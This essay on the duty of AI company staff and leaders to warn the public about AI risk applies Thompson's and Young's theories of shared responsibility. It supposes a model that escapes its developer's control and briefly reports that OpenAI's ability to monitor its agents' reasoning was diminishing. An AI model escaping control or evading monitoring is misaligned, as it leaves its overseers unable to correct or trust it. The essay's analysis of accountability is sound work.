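Suppose the developer releases a model that later escapes its control. The engineer kept the training run going but didn't choose to release the model. The safety researcher recommended a delay. His manager cut ten pages of test results to two lines on a slide, and the chief executive read the slide and approved the release. Each of them can point to somebody who did more or knew more. If none of them was responsible for the release, it is hard to say which of them should have warned the public.

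### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that nobody seems responsible for it. Thompson thought that we should ask what each official did and what excuses they have. He thought that two common solutions, holding the person at the top responsible for everything and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility.

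He returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), where he argues that a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that she helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The engineer might deny that she caused anything, because somebody else would have done her job. Thompson replies that if this excuses her, it also excuses her replacement, and the next replacement, until nobody is responsible. He therefore asks whether the release would have required her work if no substitute had been available. It would have, so she helped to cause it. That doesn't make her as responsible as the chief executive. Thompson thinks we can name an executive as one of the main causes of an oil spill if he neglected his duty, even if he did less to cause it than the workers on the rig.

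The chief executive might plead ignorance, since the slide left out the worst result. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be negligent, the chief executive needn't have foreseen what this particular manager would leave out. He knew his staff were in a hurry, and a competent executive expects people in a hurry to cut corners on safety.

A chief executive might also say that competition left him no choice. Thompson compares officials who say this to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain has a choice, though he would have preferred better options. Similarly, a chief executive who really can't slow down alone can still decide what to tell people while he carries on.

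Once we have given everyone their share of the blame for a disaster, the shares may look tiny beside it. Thompson's solution is to hold people responsible for how an organisation works as well as for what it does. If the chief executive knows that bad news often doesn't reach him, and he could change this but doesn't, he is responsible for what follows. The engineer can't redesign the company, though she can complain about the slides. Thompson also wants organisations to appoint independent overseers who know the organisation well.

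### Young's four measures

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young considered people much further from the harm, such as a shopper who buys a T-shirt made in a sweatshop. Nobody can trace a seamstress's 12-hour day to one shopper, and blaming him for it seems unfair. But Young (2005) thought he would also be wrong to say it had nothing to do with him. In her view, everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting together.

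The shopper and the head of the clothing company don't have to do the same things. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) began to set out how people should work out their own part, and her later book *Responsibility for Justice* uses four measures. Power is a person's influence over the system, privilege is what she gains from it, and interest is her stake in changing it. Collective ability is how easily she can act with others, for example through a union.

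The chief executive has far more power and privilege than the engineer. They have the same interest in avoiding extinction, since both would die. But the engineer has a good deal of collective ability. She has thousands of colleagues who understand the problem, and "Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to Nolan. If several hundred engineers refused to work on a training run, the company would struggle to replace them. Young's measures therefore suggest different tasks for the two, with the chief executive using his authority and the engineer organising with her colleagues.

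Young also discussed factory owners who say they can't afford to pay better wages because their competitors would undercut them. She thought this excuse was often plausible, and noted the usual argument for a legal minimum, which is that it stops worse employers from undercutting decent ones. The excuse is familiar from AI, and a leader who makes it should want a minimum standard for AI companies too.

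However, her theory was designed for people who take part in a system without directing it. The chief executive directs his company, so he is more like the factory manager than the shopper, and Young thought a manager who mistreated people could be blamed in the ordinary way.

Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, also doubts that taking part in an injustice is what matters. He argues that people who could disrupt a trade in child prostitution may have a responsibility to do so even if they have no part in it. He suspects that participation seems important because most participants also cause the injustice, benefit from it or can change it. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, accepts that people in different positions have different responsibilities, but disputes that privilege or greater influence explains why. Gunnemyr's suggestion is convincing, and a good reason to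 compare the chief executive and the engineer on each ground separately.

### The engineer and the chief executive

Easy rescue, causal contribution and profit give the chief executive the same kind of duty as the engineer, but a greater one. The other three grounds require different things of him, because he decides what the company keeps secret and speaks for it in public.

| Ground | Engineer | Safety researcher | Professor | Chief executive |
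|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy rescue | Sign a joint letter and add her own estimate | The same | Write an article in her own name | Give frank public answers |
| Inside knowledge | Say what people in her position believe; do more if few others know of an incident | Press for publication of the failures he has found; if refused, say the safeguards are inadequate | Nothing more than other experts | Publish test results, so that people depend on him less |
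| Causal contribution | Warn in her own name, even at the risk of a serious career setback | The same if his work mainly speeds up releases; little or nothing if it makes a catastrophe less likely | Mention her method in the article, at little sacrifice | Warn plainly and repeatedly, even if he loses his position |
| Profit | No duty to warn; declare her shares if she speaks | The same | Nothing | No duty to warn; declare his much larger stake |
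| Professional role | Little or nothing | Warn managers, then an authority, then the public, even at the risk of his job | Explain her field honestly and correct misleading claims | Keep the company's promises or admit they have lapsed |
| Right to know | Correct the company's reassurances if she knows they are false | Say so if the company's report hides a serious failure and nobody else will correct it | Nothing at present | Publish a plain account of the risks without waiting for anyone to ask |

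In the table, the safety researcher owes almost as much as the chief executive, although he has no authority. An ordinary researcher in such a job can therefore owe more than a senior colleague who runs, say, the sales team.

### What only a leader can do

A waiter who knows that the kitchen fries everything in peanut oil can tell the customers at his own tables. The restaurant's owner can print it on the menu, tell the other waiters to mention it, or change the oil, so the owner's duty differs from the waiter's in what it requires as well as in how many customers it covers.

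Leaders are freer than ordinary researchers to publish internal results, for example. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures on how well the company's models had learnt to predict its own internal code. He could do this because he and his colleagues decide what OpenAI keeps confidential. Sam Altman praised him on X, writing that OpenAI was providing "a lot of transparency" (NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits* (2026)). An engineer who posted the same figures without permission could easily have lost her job. Seven weeks earlier OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, because it suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers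 Over Signal Chats*. They deny breaking any rules, and the information in their case was different from Pachocki's.

Leaders can also free other people to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo could refuse to sign OpenAI's agreement never to criticise the company, but he couldn't release the former colleagues who had signed. OpenAI released them once the agreement became public. This is probably the easiest of a leader's duties to meet, since lifting a gag clause reveals no trade secrets and takes one decision. Google's leaders could still do it for the DeepMind staff whose old contracts contain such a clause.

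Finally, a leader can correct what the company has told people. If the chief executive withdraws a safety report, readers know not to rely on it, whereas an engineer who writes that the report is wrong leaves them to decide whether to believe one employee or a large company.

### What leaders have said

Leaders of AI companies have warned the public many times. In May 2023, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were among those who signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

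In November 2025 OpenAI wrote in a blog post that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic, and that "obviously" nobody should deploy them without being able to control them. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) called this one of the company's starkest warnings yet. The same month, Amodei told CBS that AI companies had to talk about the dangers, or they could end up like the tobacco and opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and kept quiet. Unlike his remark about feeling obligated to warn the world, this comparison implies that silence would wrong people. It also applies much better to people who sell a dangerous product than to well-informed bystanders.

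In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay about the risks of powerful AI. He listed AI companies among those risks and admitted this was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to write. He thought the companies could, for example, use their products to brainwash millions of users. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he also warned that the money to be made from AI would tempt leaders to play down the danger.

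In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) called for "extreme caution" and wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines much smarter than people. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, partly "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this".

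Six days later Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that the risks were too great for the industry to continue at its current pace. He promised to let outside evaluators check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*).

Along with the figures he released in November, Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to push their models past a common limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limit would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of two is as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. OpenAI reported the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite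 até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities were about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thought new abilities might appear when the logarithm reached around 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about two, but he didn't know what they would be.

This warning is much more useful than the sentence from 2023 because other experts can argue with it. Pachocki also listed the measure's weaknesses. Mint's *Explained* quotes him admitting that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build something much more dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that he didn't propose a figure for the first limit or a date when it would apply. No other company had agreed to it when he published.

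### Warning people and carrying on

Tobacco companies now print warnings on cigarette packets and still sell the cigarettes. Few people think the warnings make the business respectable, but smokers can at least read them and quit, whereas people who read Amodei's essays can't opt out of being exposed to AI.

OpenAI's leaders have given people reason to ask whether they mean what they write. The company released GPT-6 Astra three days before *An Alien Mind* (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). On 28 August, according to Nolan, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself.

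The duty to warn is separate from any duty to stop building, so even an honest warning won't satisfy somebody who thinks leaders should stop. But continuing to build may also make people take the warning less seriously. If a ferry captain announces that the hull may be cracked and then sells tickets for the next crossing, his passengers will reasonably assume that the crack isn't serious. A leader who warns people and keeps building should therefore say roughly how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, admit that his own company contributes to the danger, explain why he is continuing, and say what would make him stop.

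Pachocki does some of this well. He explained that OpenAI pursued self-improving AI because he thought it was the only way to stay at the frontier, but he doubted that researchers as a whole should greatly speed up AI research. He also thought that the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend people against other AI, and that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Readers who disagree with him can still see why he hasn't stopped. However, *An Alien Mind* doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, and its promise that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed" lets OpenAI decide when that is. The promise isn't empty, since the company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month over safety concerns.

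Amodei has been more open about the odds. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. But Wiblin criticises Anthropic for privately promoting a draft federal law that would make it very hard to halt a dangerous training run. The commerce secretary would have to convince a single court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less drastic would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin wasn't sure that a credible 10% chance of extinction within a year would meet that test.

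Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had some reason to fear giving the Trump administration more discretion, because people in it had been very hostile to the company. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. People can agree about the risk of extinction and still disagree about who should be able to stop a training run, so most of the draft is consistent with Amodei's warnings. The exception is a provision that would have barred states from making companies publish their safety plans or report incidents. A leader who warns the public in his essays shouldn't ask Congress to let other companies disclose less.

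A leader who keeps building AI can meet the duty to warn, but has to do more than say that AI is dangerous. Pachocki and Amodei have come closer to meeting that duty than a chief executive who signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 and then went back to launching products.

### Shareholders

A chief executive might say that he would like to warn people, but that he and the other directors have a duty to their shareholders, who would lose money if he did.

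A landlord mustn't hide a gas leak from her tenants. Her managing agent mustn't hide it either, because she can't give him a permission she doesn't have. Similarly, shareholders who aren't entitled to hide a deadly risk from the public can't require directors to hide it for them. Shareholders are also members of the public, and someone whose pension includes a few AI shares would probably rather lose some money than not hear about a serious risk to her life.

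The duty to shareholders leaves directors room to warn the public. American courts rarely overrule an honest business decision, and a director can usually argue that candour protects the company's reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, so their directors are supposed to consider more than profit.

Investors can still replace a chief executive whose warnings they dislike, but his part in creating the danger requires him to take that risk.

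### Would anyone believe him?

People have good reasons to distrust a chief executive's warnings, including that they may be marketing. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote on X on 15 August 2026 that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought that being honest about the risks was no worse for the industry's credibility than ignoring them, and possibly better. Ma also points out that Amodei and Altman had softened their predictions about job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the timing makes it hard to tell.

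Distrust makes a leader's warning less effective, but not useless. Suppose the chief executive reaches 100 times as many people as the engineer, but each person is only a fifth as likely to believe him as her. His warning would still convince 20 times as many people as hers.

A chief executive whom nobody believes can also offer evidence that people don't have to take on trust, as a restaurant owner does by putting the label from the oil drum in the window. He should publish test results, let outside evaluators in, and allow his staff to disagree with him publicly. Distrust is therefore a reason for him to disclose more, and it doesn't excuse the engineer for leaving the warning to him.

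### Who sees the danger?

Leaders may also be the wrong people to warn the public if their staff understand the danger better. The evidence is mixed. In his reply to Jacob Coxon, Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But several of the anonymous staff who spoke to Mills in November said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

Marks leads a safety team at Anthropic, so he has had a good view of his senior colleagues, but his is still one person's account of who worries most. It may also reflect Anthropic, whose founders worried about safety from the beginning, more than the evidence. What staff told Mills is hard to assess because readers can't tell which executives they meant or how often the staff had met them.

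Both accounts could easily be true. A chief executive can worry about superintelligence causing human extinction and still have seen only two lines on a slide about what went wrong in a recent test.

If Marks is right, a leader who sounds calmer in public than his junior staff is probably holding back more than they are. If the staff are right, the leader first has to find out what is going on. On Thompson's view of negligence, a chief executive can't excuse himself by saying that nobody told him if he gave people reasons not to tell him.

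OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers shows how this can happen even when the facts are disputed. Korbak had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believes the company fired him for it. He was also OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and was told he had communicated with it in the wrong way. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust", and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

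Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Pachocki had written in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing", so this isn't a clear case of leaders missing a danger that their staff could see. The bigger worry is how the remaining staff will react. Wang thought the message to them was that they could lose their jobs without explanation for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). If they believe this, even wrongly, the company's leaders will hear about fewer problems.

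Thompson noticed a related problem for overseers, who need to be independent but learn much of what they need to know through friendships with people inside the organisation. A company will get little benefit from outside evaluators if it makes its staff afraid to talk to them. The engineer can report bad news herself, but she can't make it safe for others to do so. A leader therefore has to protect these conversations and tell staff clearly what they may and may not say.

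### What is left for the ordinary researcher

Leaders have greater duties, but ordinary researchers have some too. One of the engineer's colleagues makes the company's chatbots answer faster. He shares the engineer's fears, but he has no unusual knowledge, contributes little to the danger, and has a family to support. Even he has four duties, which are the minimum for anyone who works on AI.

An AI researcher must not mislead people. If a friend asks over dinner whether his company has safety under control, and he says yes to avoid spoiling the evening, he has wronged her a little. People are also more likely to believe him about AI safety than they would a bank employee.

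A researcher must answer truthfully when people ask what he thinks. This is demanding because his silence can mislead them too. If a woman asks a man whether the ice on a lake is thick enough, and he shrugs and walks out onto it, she will take this as a yes. Someone who works at an AI company and never mentions any danger gives much the same impression.

A researcher should correct false reassurance from his own company. If it announces that a model passed a test he knows it failed, he should ask his managers to correct the announcement. If they won't, he should make sure that somebody else who can correct it knows. If nobody corrects it, he should say publicly that the model failed. He could lose his job for this, so it is reasonable to limit the duty to serious dangers and to things he knows rather than suspects.

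Finally, he should join others in speaking. Young's theory is most useful here, because one person who makes chatbots faster can't change the industry and doesn't have to try alone. He can sign a letter he agrees with or add his name to an internal objection. Wiblin thinks this kind of pressure has worked surprisingly well given how little of it there has been, partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. He advocates such pressure, so he may be too optimistic, but Google did make its promise about the lifetime clause after dozens of staff had begun discussing it. Joining others is also safer, because a company can fire three researchers much more easily than 300.

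The engineer owes the public more than this minimum because she keeps the largest training runs going. A researcher who thinks the danger is negligible owes the same minimum as everybody else, and when people ask, he should tell them he isn't worried.
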